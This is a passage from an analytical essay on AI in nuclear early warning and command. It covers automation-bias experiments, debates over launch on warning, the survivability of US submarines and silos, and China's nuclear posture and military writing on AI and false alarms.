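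A better network could probably extract more information from early tracking data, but it cannot calculate a turn the missile has not yet made. At most, it could add a probability for each place on a map of the threatened area, and those probabilities would rest partly on assumptions about what the attacker wants to hit.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A human check protects against errors only if the person sometimes overrules the machine when it is wrong. In the simulator study that Field described, the pilots had intended to check an automated fire warning but acted on it without doing so. More recent experiments have studied military decisions.

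In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short training course could make operators trust the software more without making them better at judging it.

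Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues (2024) tested a more hurried decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Several hundred volunteers controlled a simulated armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their minds. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing.

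The volunteers were not trained officers, and their task was harder than a warning crew's in one way, because they saw an image briefly and could not look at it again. The false alarm of November 1979 showed that a person can check a machine quickly if independent evidence is already on the screen. A person who has only the machine's conclusion and a few seconds to accept it can rely on little except trust in the machine. The theatre crews press a button twice to release a report, which prevents accidental releases but does not correct a mistaken judgment.

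If operators trust the software too much, they might not question a false alarm from a program that announces attacks, or they might accept the label "false" on a real missile from a filter like Northrop Grumman's. Experience would encourage the second mistake, because with 1,200 false tracks for every real one, an operator who rejected every track would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

There is usually time for a short human check. In an ICBM attack, a one-minute check would use about a third of the time that instant analysis could save. In an attack by an orbital weapon disguised as a satellite, it would use a third to a half. Leaving people out of the assessment would therefore save about one more minute, but it would remove the safeguard that exposed the error in 1979.

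Agahi cites the use of AI in conventional war as a warning. During the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets much faster. On 28 February a strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi treats the strike as an example of acting on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence, but the AI's part in it is still unclear. Newsweek reported in November that US officials also blamed outdated intelligence and warnings that had been ignored, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings.

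### Where Shanahan would and would not use AI

Shanahan, the retired general who in 2019 ruled out AI for nuclear command and control, gave a more detailed view in 2025. He sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research. He also accepts that it might help early warning by detecting and tracking an adversary's systems more consistently. He thinks the decision to launch must stay with people, and he expects the dangers of much faster decisions, or of less human involvement in them, to outweigh the benefits.

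Shanahan worries most about AI that influences a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear command system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems used for nuclear command, control and communications, and many ordinary intelligence and weapons networks feed information into them. For example, an image-recognition program might wrongly identify a missile launcher, and an analyst might include it in a report that reached the president's advisers. Nobody in the conference would think to check the identification, because they wouldn't know that a machine had originally made it.

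He would therefore require officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, in assessments that support nuclear options. In September 2025 he considered such models too brittle, biased and opaque for this work. They have improved a great deal since then and may no longer be too brittle. The case for disclosure still holds, because even a reliable model can be wrong about a particular launcher.

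Shanahan also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command and control systems. SciTec's announcement a month later casts doubt on this, at least if software that processes missile warnings counts as part of those systems.

Governments have been inconsistent about the same boundary. France, Britain and the United States told the United Nations in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Shanahan, the first draft of an American declaration on military AI contained similar wording, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

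### The case that AI could buy time

Some analysts agree with Hays that AI could give leaders longer to think. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises their reasoning that AI can process far more data than a person under pressure, so it might detect an attack earlier and be better at telling it from a false alarm. The same tools could also look for weaknesses in a country's own command system, or help inspectors verify an arms control agreement, which might prevent some crises.

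*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), an essay from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that AI can flag unusual activity in seconds but that judging an adversary's intentions is much harder to speed up. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, governments detected them easily but still had to judge whether China was sending a political signal, coercing Taiwan or preparing for war.

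The RSIS essay also says that sensible precautions after an early warning, such as moving forces or increasing surveillance, can look to the other side like preparations for an attack. It suggests asking whether a response is visible, whether it is reversible, and whether it creates commitments or closes off other choices. By those tests, alerting advisers privately is a much safer response to an AI warning than sending bombers into the air where an adversary can see them.

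Predicting an attack before any missile is launched would give the most warning time, and the Soviet Union tried to do this with VRYAN, a computer program that estimated the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that Soviet officials fed it selected information that tended to confirm their belief that the United States was aggressive. Its biased output contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Today's models are far more capable, but they can still give the wrong answer if they calculate accurately from one-sided reports.

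### Automation as a way to coerce

Schwartz and Horowitz's own experiments concern a different reason to automate. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it, because its leader could always back down at the last moment. Handing the decision to a machine programmed to launch might make the threat more convincing, because the machine would not back down. A driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel for the same reason.

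Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin first warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Participants then read an explicit nuclear threat, which took one of two forms. In one, AI would launch at least one nuclear weapon if Russia's early warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In the other, humans remained in control.

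The first study, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about the human one. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's red line (20 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent). A second study, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but it no longer made them significantly more willing to give in.

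The last study, in October 2024, involved 117 Members of Parliament. Each read about all three threats, with the two explicit ones in random order. The table gives their average answers.

| Type of threat | Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to give in (seven-point scale) | Estimated chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 34.3% | 2.5 | not reported |
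| Explicit, not automated | 38.5% | 2.8 | 26.3% |
| Explicit, automated | 39.1% | 3.0 | 28.2% |

The MPs' results were nearly the reverse of those in the second public study. The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more credible, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line. After seeing the results, Schwartz and Horowitz guessed that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that backing down from a machine would be easier to explain to voters.

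The scenario also made the threat more credible than it might be in reality, because British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Russia had switched the system on. A real adversary might suspect a bluff. In a real crisis, MPs would also have to answer to allies, advisers and voters, and a questionnaire cannot reproduce those pressures.

These findings don't show whether AI would assess a warning accurately. In the first study, the public put the risk of accidental nuclear use more than 13 percentage points higher under automation, which measures their fear of the system rather than its failure rate. A government trying to frighten its opponent could even find such fear useful.

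This motive for automation does not depend on short warning times. A government that wanted to tie its own hands could have the same reason to automate even if missiles took a day to arrive. It would also gain from announcing the system, whereas a government worried only about a surprise attack might keep it secret. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that they do not recommend building such a system.

### What tests can and cannot measure

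Some of the gaps in the evidence are easy to fill. The Space Force could run new software alongside its crews without letting it affect their work, then report how many real launches it missed. It could also give crews deliberately wrong advice during exercises and record how often they noticed, first with one minute to decide and then with ten seconds. These tests would be much closer to the real task than the experiments with volunteers. DIU plans to have companies demonstrate their products in an unclassified setting. Those demonstrations can reveal whether the software is slow or unstable, but not how it handles the classified data it is meant to merge.

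A real nuclear attack would differ from the tests in ways that nobody can measure beforehand. The attacker would probably interfere with sensors and networks, so the software might receive only fragments of the kind of data it was trained on. An error in one program might also spread to others and cause several to fail together. Shanahan writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole American nuclear command system in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and war games essential but insufficient. Officers in an exercise know that the missiles are not real. Test launches can show that software recognises a missile, but they do not put a president under attack or force an officer to decide whether to trust software that reports an attack with high confidence when radar detects nothing.

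## Whether survivable forces remove the need to launch quickly

The time-compression argument assumes that a leader must decide before the first warheads land. No test can show how a president would judge a warning during a real attack, but that judgment could wait if enough weapons would survive to retaliate. The United States is a good case for examining the assumption because it publishes more about its nuclear forces than any other state and keeps more than half of its deployed warheads on submarines.

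### What would survive a surprise attack

The US Navy has 14 Ohio-class ballistic missile submarines, eight based near Bangor in Washington State and six at Kings Bay in Georgia. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, estimate that eight to ten are usually at sea. Each boat carries up to 20 Trident missiles with an average of four or five warheads each, or about 90 warheads per boat. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* gives the same number of boats on patrol.

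Suppose an attack destroyed every silo, every bomber and every submarine in port. The surviving force would be:

8 to 10 boats × 90 warheads = 720 to 900 warheads

About 970 warheads are deployed on submarines, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The attack would therefore destroy between 70 and 250 of these warheads in port. The most common type has a yield of 90 kilotons, about six times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

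Only some of the surviving boats could fire immediately. Kristensen and colleagues think four or five are on "hard alert" in their patrol areas, while the others would need hours or days to reach full alert.

| Submarines that survive and can fire | Boats | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| All those at sea | 8 to 10 | 720 to 900 |
| Only those on hard alert | 4 or 5 | 360 to 450 |
| A single boat | 1 | about 90 |

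Some missiles would fail. If a fifth of them did, eight boats would still deliver about 580 warheads.

Wolfe (2026), who directs the Navy's submarine missile programmes, told Congress that submarines are the most survivable part of the nuclear force and carry over two thirds of deployed warheads. That share is correct for warheads on ballistic missiles, but it falls to about 58 per cent if the count includes weapons stored at American bomber bases. The Navy has an interest in promoting its submarines, but the estimate of 720 to 900 does not depend on its testimony.

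### Why retaliation can wait

A Trident missile can destroy the same city or military base whether the crew fires it before the incoming warheads land or a day later. Its range is more than 12,000 km, so a submarine would rarely have to travel far to bring its targets within range. Patrols last 77 days on average, and the longest by an Ohio-class boat lasted 140, so most of the surviving crews could wait days or weeks for an order.

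A president who waited would also learn whether the attack was real, because a false alarm ends without explosions. After a real attack, the president would know roughly how large it was and what it had hit, and might know more about who was responsible. That knowledge is valuable because, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out, nobody can recall or destroy an American ICBM or submarine missile after launch.

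With 720 warheads safe at sea, the United States would lose at most some additional weapons and some time by waiting to launch, whereas it might lose its entire ability to retaliate if all its weapons were in silos.

Lowther and McGiffin partly accept this reasoning. They write that a force built to strike second could persuade an adversary that the new weapons offered too little advantage to justify the risk of a first strike. But they and other defenders of prompt launch have several replies.

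### Missiles that cannot move

The reply with the clearest numbers behind it concerns the 400 Minuteman III missiles, each with one warhead, in silos across five states. An attacker knows where the silos are. Concrete and steel protect a silo against a near miss but not against a direct hit by a large warhead. If each attacking warhead has a probability p of destroying its silo, and the attacker aims n warheads at each, the average number of missiles left is:

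400 × (1 − p)ⁿ

If each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, an attack on 400 silos would leave 80 missiles with one warhead per silo and 16 with two. This assumes that the warheads fail independently. In practice, debris from the first explosion might destroy the second warhead, and a few more silos would then survive.

A president who rode out an attack of this size would therefore lose nearly all the silo-based missiles. But the attacker would have to use 800 warheads to destroy 400 missiles. That is about half of the roughly 1,600 warheads that Russia has deployed on ballistic missiles, by Kristensen and Korda's count, and more than China's entire stockpile of about 620.

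Launching the silo missiles in time would add 400 warheads to the 720 to 900 at sea. Some of the extra warheads would hit Russian silos that were already empty, as Odom objected in the Carter White House. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that even the Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III, could reach China, North Korea or Iran without flying over Russia. An American president retaliating against China on warning might therefore send hundreds of missiles towards Russian radars, and Russian officers would have only minutes to work out their targets. Submarines can fire from other directions, and more than 60 per cent of their patrols are now in the Pacific.

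The United States could make early launch more tempting by putting more warheads in its silos. Half of the Minuteman missiles can carry two or three warheads, and the Air Force has about 800 available for the whole force. If it loaded them all, a president who waited out an attack by 800 warheads would lose 800 instead of 400. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026. TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, has since said the "decision space is open" on the number of warheads.

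### An early launch cannot stop warheads in flight

Lowther and McGiffin object that many Americans would die before any response. This objection is not decisive, because launching sooner would not save those people: American retaliatory missiles do not intercept incoming ones.

In the timeline for an ICBM attack, the first warheads land at minute 30. If the president gave the order at minute 15 and the silo missiles launched at minute 17, they would land at about minute 47, well after the first attack was over.

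An early launch could save lives only by destroying weapons that the attacker had held back. If the president instead ordered submarines to fire five minutes after impact, they would need 12 minutes to prepare and their missiles would fly for 15 to 30 minutes, landing between about minute 62 and minute 77. An early launch would therefore hit the attacker's reserves 15 to 30 minutes sooner. But Russia also has warning satellites and could fire its remaining silo missiles while the American ones were in the air. Its submarines and mobile launchers would be hard to hit at any time.

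Once deterrence has failed, retaliating quickly does very little to protect anyone from the first wave. Shelter, evacuation and missile defence might save some of the people under attack, and none of them requires a decision to retaliate.

### Whether the surviving force has the right weapons

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that supporters of silo-based missiles call them the most "responsive" part of the American force because a president can use them faster than submarines or bombers. Silo-based missiles were also the most accurate for a long time, but that advantage has shrunk. Kristensen and colleagues quote budget documents saying that the upgraded Trident submarine missile can destroy hardened targets.

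A force of submarines alone would still be awkward to use for a small response. The Navy has at most about 25 low-yield, 8-kiloton warheads, and each boat carries them on only one or two missiles. Firing one would reveal roughly where the boat and its remaining missiles were. The country under attack would also see a Trident launch without knowing which warhead the missile carried.

Bombers can take off to show resolve and then turn back. But they normally carry no nuclear weapons and use only three nuclear bases, so a surprise attack could destroy most of them on the ground. Since 2019 their crews have practised spreading the bombers across smaller airfields, as they would in a crisis. An attacker would then have to hit more places, but dispersal takes time, and an opponent with enough long-range weapons could still hit many of the airfields.

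Lyons (2026) argues in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency* that the minimum force needed to retaliate is not enough, and that the United States must be able to deter opponents and reassure allies under several strains at once. The 720 surviving warheads look less ample if a president wants to hold half back to deter a second country. That would leave 360 for the first, and perhaps half of those would be ready to fire immediately.

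This is a good argument for a larger or more varied survivable force, but a weaker one for deciding quickly. A limited attack would leave most of the silos standing, so the president would still have the responsive missiles afterwards. Only a very large attack could destroy them, and after such an attack the president would have less use for finely graded responses. A nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which the Navy expects to have in the early 2030s, would add options without depending on early launch.

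### If submarines became easier to find

Better sensing is a more serious challenge because it could weaken the whole argument for waiting. Underwater drones, larger sensor networks and AI that picks faint signals out of ocean noise might one day let an adversary track submarines it cannot find now.

Finding one boat would not be enough. The attacker would have to find and sink all of them at nearly the same time. If eight were at sea and the attacker had the same independent chance of destroying each one, the results would be:

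| Chance of destroying each boat | Chance that at least one survives | Average number of surviving warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 360 |
| 80% | 83% | 144 |
| 90% | 57% | 72 |

Even an attacker with an 80 per cent chance of destroying each submarine would have a five-in-six chance of facing at least one surviving submarine with about 90 warheads, and few governments would start a war at that risk.

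The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the chances of finding each submarine are independent. A sensing method good enough to find one Ohio-class boat might find all of them, since they share a design. A stolen patrol plan or broken code could have the same effect. The attacker's chance of total success would then be far higher than the table shows.

The Navy's answer is the Columbia class, which will have electric motors instead of louder mechanical gears. Kristensen and colleagues expect the new boats to be much quieter, but the first is 17 months late and might not arrive until March 2029. Depending on how many old boats the Navy keeps in service, the number available for operations could fall below 12 for about three years, leaving an attacker fewer to find.

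If an adversary could reliably destroy the submarines, the silo missiles would become the main means of retaliation, and the pressure to launch them on warning would return. No public evidence shows that any country is close to being able to do this. The United States would probably have years to respond, for example by varying patrols or building mobile land-based missiles.

### Losing weapons and losing the ability to give orders

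Surviving submarines are of no use to a government that cannot send them orders. Wright and Fetter find it extremely difficult to imagine an attack that would destroy a large fraction of American nuclear forces, but they point out that there are few key command targets. They name five: the White House, the Pentagon, Joint Base Andrews near Washington, STRATCOM's base at Offutt in Nebraska, and the Raven Rock bunker north-west of Washington. Andrews and Offutt matter because the main command aircraft fly from them.

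Comparing the number of warheads needed for different attacks shows why the command system is the more vulnerable.

| Target | Number of sites | Warheads at two per site |
|---|---|---|
| Silo-based missiles | 400 | 800 |
| Underground centres that launch those missiles | 45 | 90 |
| Main national command sites | 5 | 10 |

The launch centres are a middle case. Five of them share control of each group of 50 silos. The plans for the Sentinel missile would replace the present 45 centres with 24, which would give an attacker fewer sites to hit. If the centres are destroyed, crews in aircraft can still launch the missiles, provided the aircraft are flying.

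Weapons that arrive with only a few minutes' warning fit the last row of the table much better than the first. A country could not disguise hundreds of orbital weapons as satellites or bring hundreds of cruise missile launchers close to the coast unnoticed, but it might get ten warheads into position undetected. An attack that small would threaten the people who give orders more than the forces that carry them out.

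Launching on warning is a poor defence against a decapitation strike because it relies on the leaders the strike is meant to kill. The president would have to be alive, reachable and briefed within the few minutes of warning. A government that fears such a strike therefore needs a way to retaliate after its capital has been destroyed.

The best reply to the argument for waiting is Lowther and McGiffin's worry that surviving submarines may never receive an order. An order can get out only if someone with the authority to give it survives and at least one link to the forces does too. If each of n independent links has a chance s of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The chance that an order gets out is this figure multiplied by the chance that someone with authority survives.

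The numbers below are invented. In this example, the president has a 30 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack, each link has the same chance, and a successor in a secret place has a 90 per cent chance.

| Arrangement | Someone with authority survives | At least one link survives | An order gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| President only, four links | 30% | 76% | 23% |
| President only, eight links | 30% | 94% | 28% |
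| President and successor, four links | 93% | 76% | 71% |
| President and successor, eight links | 93% | 94% | 88% |

Doubling the number of links does little if nobody is alive to use them. Moving one successor to safety triples the chance of an order, and after that more links become worth the money. The real probabilities are secret and perhaps unknown, but a planner should strengthen whichever half of the system is weaker.

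Links can also fail together. Hays warns that replacing old analogue equipment with digital networks may make the command system faster and more resilient but will expose it to new attacks through computers and radio interference. A single software flaw could disable eight links as easily as four. A cyberattack might also trigger no missile warning, so faster software for assessing satellite and radar data would not detect it.

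An attacker would also face uncertainty. Submarines can stay at sea for weeks, and in that time a successor might emerge or technicians might restore a communications link. To prevent retaliation, the attacker would have to keep every successor and every link out of action throughout. Delaying retaliation would help the attacker only if it could use the time to make itself safe, and it would still not know where the submarines were.

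### What the other remedies would buy

Several changes that need no AI would reduce the pressure to decide before impact. They address different dangers.

| Remedy | What it buys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a successor in a crisis | Someone alive to give an order after impact | Fails if the attack comes without a crisis |
| Command aircraft already in the air | Staff and radio links that are hard to hit | Expensive to keep flying |
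| Hardened command posts | Protection from nearby explosions | May not survive a direct hit |
| Clear rules of succession | Less doubt about whose order is valid | Does nothing for broken links |
| Orders that take effect later | A decision that outlives the president | A cancellation might not arrive |
| Dropping launch on warning | No mistaken launch from the silos | Does not protect leaders |
| Limits on weapons | More warning, or fewer surprise weapons | Rivals must agree and comply |

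Aircraft and bunkers partly make up for each other's weaknesses. An aircraft on the ground needs several minutes' warning to escape, while an enemy can target a bunker because it doesn't move. Wright and Fetter mention reports of a hardened post under the White House but doubt that it would survive a direct hit by a powerful warhead. From 1961 to 1990, Strategic Air Command kept a command aircraft in the air at all times. Resuming those flights only in a crisis would cost less, but an adversary might interpret the take-offs as preparations to attack, as Soviet officers did in the Cold War.

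A list of successors is not enough to ensure that presidential authority passes clearly after an attack on Washington. An officer in an aircraft might hear from two people who each believed they were president, or from one whom nobody could identify. Officials could reduce this danger by issuing identification codes to successors before a crisis and rehearsing the transfer of authority, but giving more people working codes increases the danger of an unauthorised order.

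An order to launch later would let a president decide during an attack without launching during it. For example, the president could tell submarine crews to fire in six hours unless they received a message cancelling the order. The president would cancel it if no explosions followed, but the order would stand if the president died. Unlike Lowther and McGiffin's plan, this would leave the assessment to people, and the president would decide during the crisis instead of months or years beforehand.

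The danger is that a false alarm could coincide with a communications failure. Submarines avoid transmitting because it could reveal their positions, so the president could not easily confirm that they had received the cancellation. A safer version would reverse the default, giving a named successor or commander permission to fire only after nuclear explosions on American soil and a fresh check of the evidence. That would make an accidental war less likely, but retaliation would again depend on a surviving person and a working communications link.

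Limits on weapons could remove some of these dangers. Wright and Fetter's proposed ban on testing re-entry vehicles from orbit would make an attacker less sure of the weapon without requiring any change to American procedures. Governments can also exchange assurances. Lowther and McGiffin write that, after learning of Perimeter, the United States used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders. Such an assurance is easy to give, but the other side cannot verify it, and the government that gave it can withdraw it in a day.

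Verification has become harder since New START expired. Before Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. A new agreement would have to rebuild that routine of inspections and notifications.

A protected successor and robust command links would help most against the danger posed by short-warning weapons. Dropping launch on warning deals with a different danger, a mistaken launch from the silos. A government could do all of these things, or adopt only the first two and keep the option to launch on warning.

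### The dispute over launch on warning

American policy allows the United States to launch nuclear weapons during an attack, subject to the two-sensor rule. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said that the country retained this ability but did not rely on it for a credible response. As of February 2026, Kristensen and colleagues could not tell whether the Trump administration would conduct its own review.

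More recent statements are about the range of responses. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (Arms Control Association, August 2026) describes a shift towards planning for limited nuclear war. In September Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told the Senate that the Pentagon was "increasing [nuclear] options available to the President", according to Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026). More options do not by themselves require a faster choice, though they could take longer to explain in a one-minute briefing.

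People who want to keep the option to launch quickly value the doubt it leaves in an attacker's mind, as Reagan did in 1981. Keeping it also has few drawbacks in calm times, because the missiles stand ready anyway and a president can always decline to use them.

Opponents answer that the option is most dangerous when a president is most likely to use it. William Perry, who was defense secretary under Bill Clinton, argued in *Why It's Safe to Scrap America's ICBMs* (2016) that ICBMs could trigger an accidental war, since a president who saw an attack on the screen would have to consider launching them before they were destroyed. He would scrap them and rely on submarines and bombers. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, also campaigned for decades against launch on warning. The *Defense Primer* reports the two main arguments for cutting or scrapping ICBMs, that they raise the risk of accidental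 war and that submarines make them redundant.

The money at stake gives both sides reasons, largely unrelated to warning time, to argue about silos. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the Sentinel programme would cost $141 billion. Dodge (2025), who studies nuclear policy at the National Institute for Public Policy, notes that the new missile will have to compete with other programmes for resources.

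The United States could keep its silos and give up the option to launch on warning, though the two sides often treat them as inseparable. Even if it promised never to launch on warning, an attacker would need some 800 warheads to destroy the missiles and could not disguise such an attack as a small one. The silos would therefore keep much of their value as a deterrent. An attacker would no longer fear hitting empty silos, but that fear adds little to deterrence when the United States has 720 or more warheads at sea. Giving up the option would also remove the quickest route from a false alarm to a nuclear war.

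### Whether leaders would actually wait

Much of the case for waiting rests on the facts that an attack on the silos does not harm submarines at sea and that an American launch does not stop incoming warheads. These facts hold whoever is president, as does the finding that ten warheads threaten the command system more than they threaten the forces.

How a president would behave is harder to predict. A president whose briefing begins with the number of minutes before the silos are destroyed may feel pressed to decide within those minutes, even if the submarines make that unnecessary. Another might be unable to give any order. Hays mentions that Ronald Reagan was reportedly depressed for days after watching *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, but his reaction to a film doesn't show what he would have done after a real warning.

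The promise to retaliate later also depends on a human decision. A successor who survives an attack might see no purpose in killing millions more people. An adversary could hope for such restraint, but it would be risking its cities on the character of someone it might not be able to identify in advance. A president deciding before impact might also choose not to retaliate, so launching early does not remove the uncertainty.

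A promise to wait is also easy to break while the missiles can launch within two minutes of an order. The United States could make the policy harder to reverse by changing the silos so that a launch took hours, a step known as de-alerting. A president could not then launch on a false alarm. Critics reply that in a crisis either side might start making its missiles ready again, and the other might see this as a reason to strike before the work was finished. De-alerting would be safest for a country whose submarines could retaliate without the silos, because its leaders would have little reason to rush to make their missiles ready again.

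## States with less warning or fewer survivable forces

The case for waiting is strong in the United States because the Navy usually has eight to ten missile submarines at sea, more than any other country. China stores most of its warheads away from its missiles, Indian and Pakistani missiles need only minutes to reach the other side, and Britain and France each depend mainly on one submarine at sea. If the time-compression argument holds anywhere, it should hold in some of these countries.

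### China's warning and forces

An American ICBM would take about 30 minutes to reach China, and a submarine-launched missile fired from 2,500 km away would take about 14. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) says China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and that the alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. American crews work at about the same pace.

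China's early-warning network is thin. China had perhaps five early-warning satellites by early 2025. In *Launch on warning*, Gorgoń (2026) cites a count of at least seven large warning radars, with a reported range of about 4,000 km, but warns that losing one satellite could blind the space network.

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 warheads. They think nearly all are kept in storage, with about 34 on missiles in January 2026. Since 2020 China has built 320 silos for solid-fuel ICBMs in its northern deserts. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 contain missiles, though commercial satellite images have not shown widespread loading. China also has roughly 100 mobile ICBM launchers and six missile submarines with 12 missiles each. The submarines patrol intermittently, so on some days none may be at sea.

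An attacker who aimed two warheads at each of the 320 silos would need 640, more than China's stockpile. If each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, about 13 silos would survive. With only a third of the silos loaded, about four of those would contain missiles. Attacking the silos would use up many American warheads, but most of the surviving missiles would be on mobile launchers. Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not destroy every launcher hidden in tunnels across China's mountains.

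Chinese leaders seem less confident. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China expanded its nuclear forces mainly out of worry about whether they would survive an attack. A handful of surviving missiles might not be enough if American defences could shoot them down. China therefore needs a larger surviving force partly because of American interceptors, and faster warning would not change that.

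### The 90-second claim

On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published a review by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the main fear, that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its decision-making time from the traditional 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

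This is a forecast of how fast Americans might decide, not a measured result. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) described it as a cut in the time available for decisions in a nuclear crisis, which could suggest that Chinese leaders would get only 90 seconds of warning. American software cannot shorten their warning in this way, because a missile with a 14-minute flight takes 14 minutes to arrive however quickly the president ordered the launch. The Pentagon also gives a figure of 90 seconds, but that is the time a Chinese satellite takes to detect a launch.

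The claim makes more sense as a fear of an American first strike. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that Washington might become able to attack as soon as it saw Chinese missiles move, according to Al Bayan. Suppose a satellite spots a mobile launcher, then loses it, and the launcher drives away at speed v. By the time a warhead lands, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of up to:

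area = π × (v × (decision time + flight time))²

If the Americans decided to strike in 90 seconds and their missile took 14 minutes to arrive, the launcher could travel about 10 km at 40 km an hour. If they took 15 to 30 minutes to decide, it could travel 19 to 29 km, and the area it could be in would be 3.5 to 8 times larger. A faster decision would therefore give the attacker an advantage, provided that a president would order a nuclear strike within 90 seconds. Mountain roads would reduce the area, but the launcher might survive by sheltering in a nearby tunnel.

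Better Chinese warning software could at most help the launcher's crew fire before the warhead arrived, because it would not hide the launcher. Chinese experts disagree about how serious the danger is. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, surveyed their writing in 2025 and found some who doubted that drones could find launchers in mountain caves or destroy hardened silos.

### China's move towards launch on warning

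The Pentagon says China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch after detecting an attack but before the first explosion. In December 2024 China fired several ICBMs from a training centre in quick succession, as such a counterstrike would require. During an exercise in November 2021, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation.

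Kristensen and colleagues do not think this proves a formal change of policy. China could want the same sensors and drills to disperse its forces quickly in a crisis. They also doubt that Xi Jinping, who has purged the missile force's leadership, would normally give it warheads, and missiles without warheads cannot be used in a launch on warning even if faster software is available.

Chinese statements conflict on whether launch on warning is compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Gorgoń contrasts a 2013 military textbook, which allows a launch once an enemy attack is certain, with a 2019 statement by Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, who said that launch on warning would break the promise. Liang (2026) reports in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that China restated the promise in a white paper in November 2025. The Arms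 Control Association notes that the white paper does not confirm the Pentagon's account.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Modernizing Without Destabilizing* (2020) argued that launch on warning would add little to China's deterrent and create a security risk. It was published before China built most of its missile silos. The silos give China more to lose by waiting, but its mobile missiles still give it something to retaliate with.

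### Chinese writing on AI and false alarms

Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, conclude that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology rule. They find Chinese researchers more interested in merging satellite and radar data to reach a single assessment quickly. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missing real attacks, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. An official publication also praised a research director in the missile force for removing security measures that slowed command.

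This is worrying if it reflects practice, because a merged verdict can hide a disagreement between sensors. But a confirmation rule would probably be secret, and engineering journals publish far more about algorithms than about launch procedures. China has the hardware for a two-sensor rule, since its radars can check its satellites' detections. Richter and Tom acknowledge that a confident judgment is hard to reach.

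They think China is unlikely to have automated retaliation. In 2021 an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, the PLA Daily, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to build it. The Jamestown Foundation survey found Chinese experts who expected AI to give leaders more time by screening data faster. Others feared deception, scarce training data and poisoning, in which an adversary feeds a model misleading information. According to Al Bayan, a 2026 study from two Chinese military institutes warned that algorithms could amplify false data during a crisis.

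These arguments closely resemble the American debate, but translators choose which of them reach foreign readers. An academy researcher may be warning about American AI to win funding for Chinese AI, or may be repeating an American article. The Jamestown survey cautions that such writing has limited value for predicting what China will do.

### Russia

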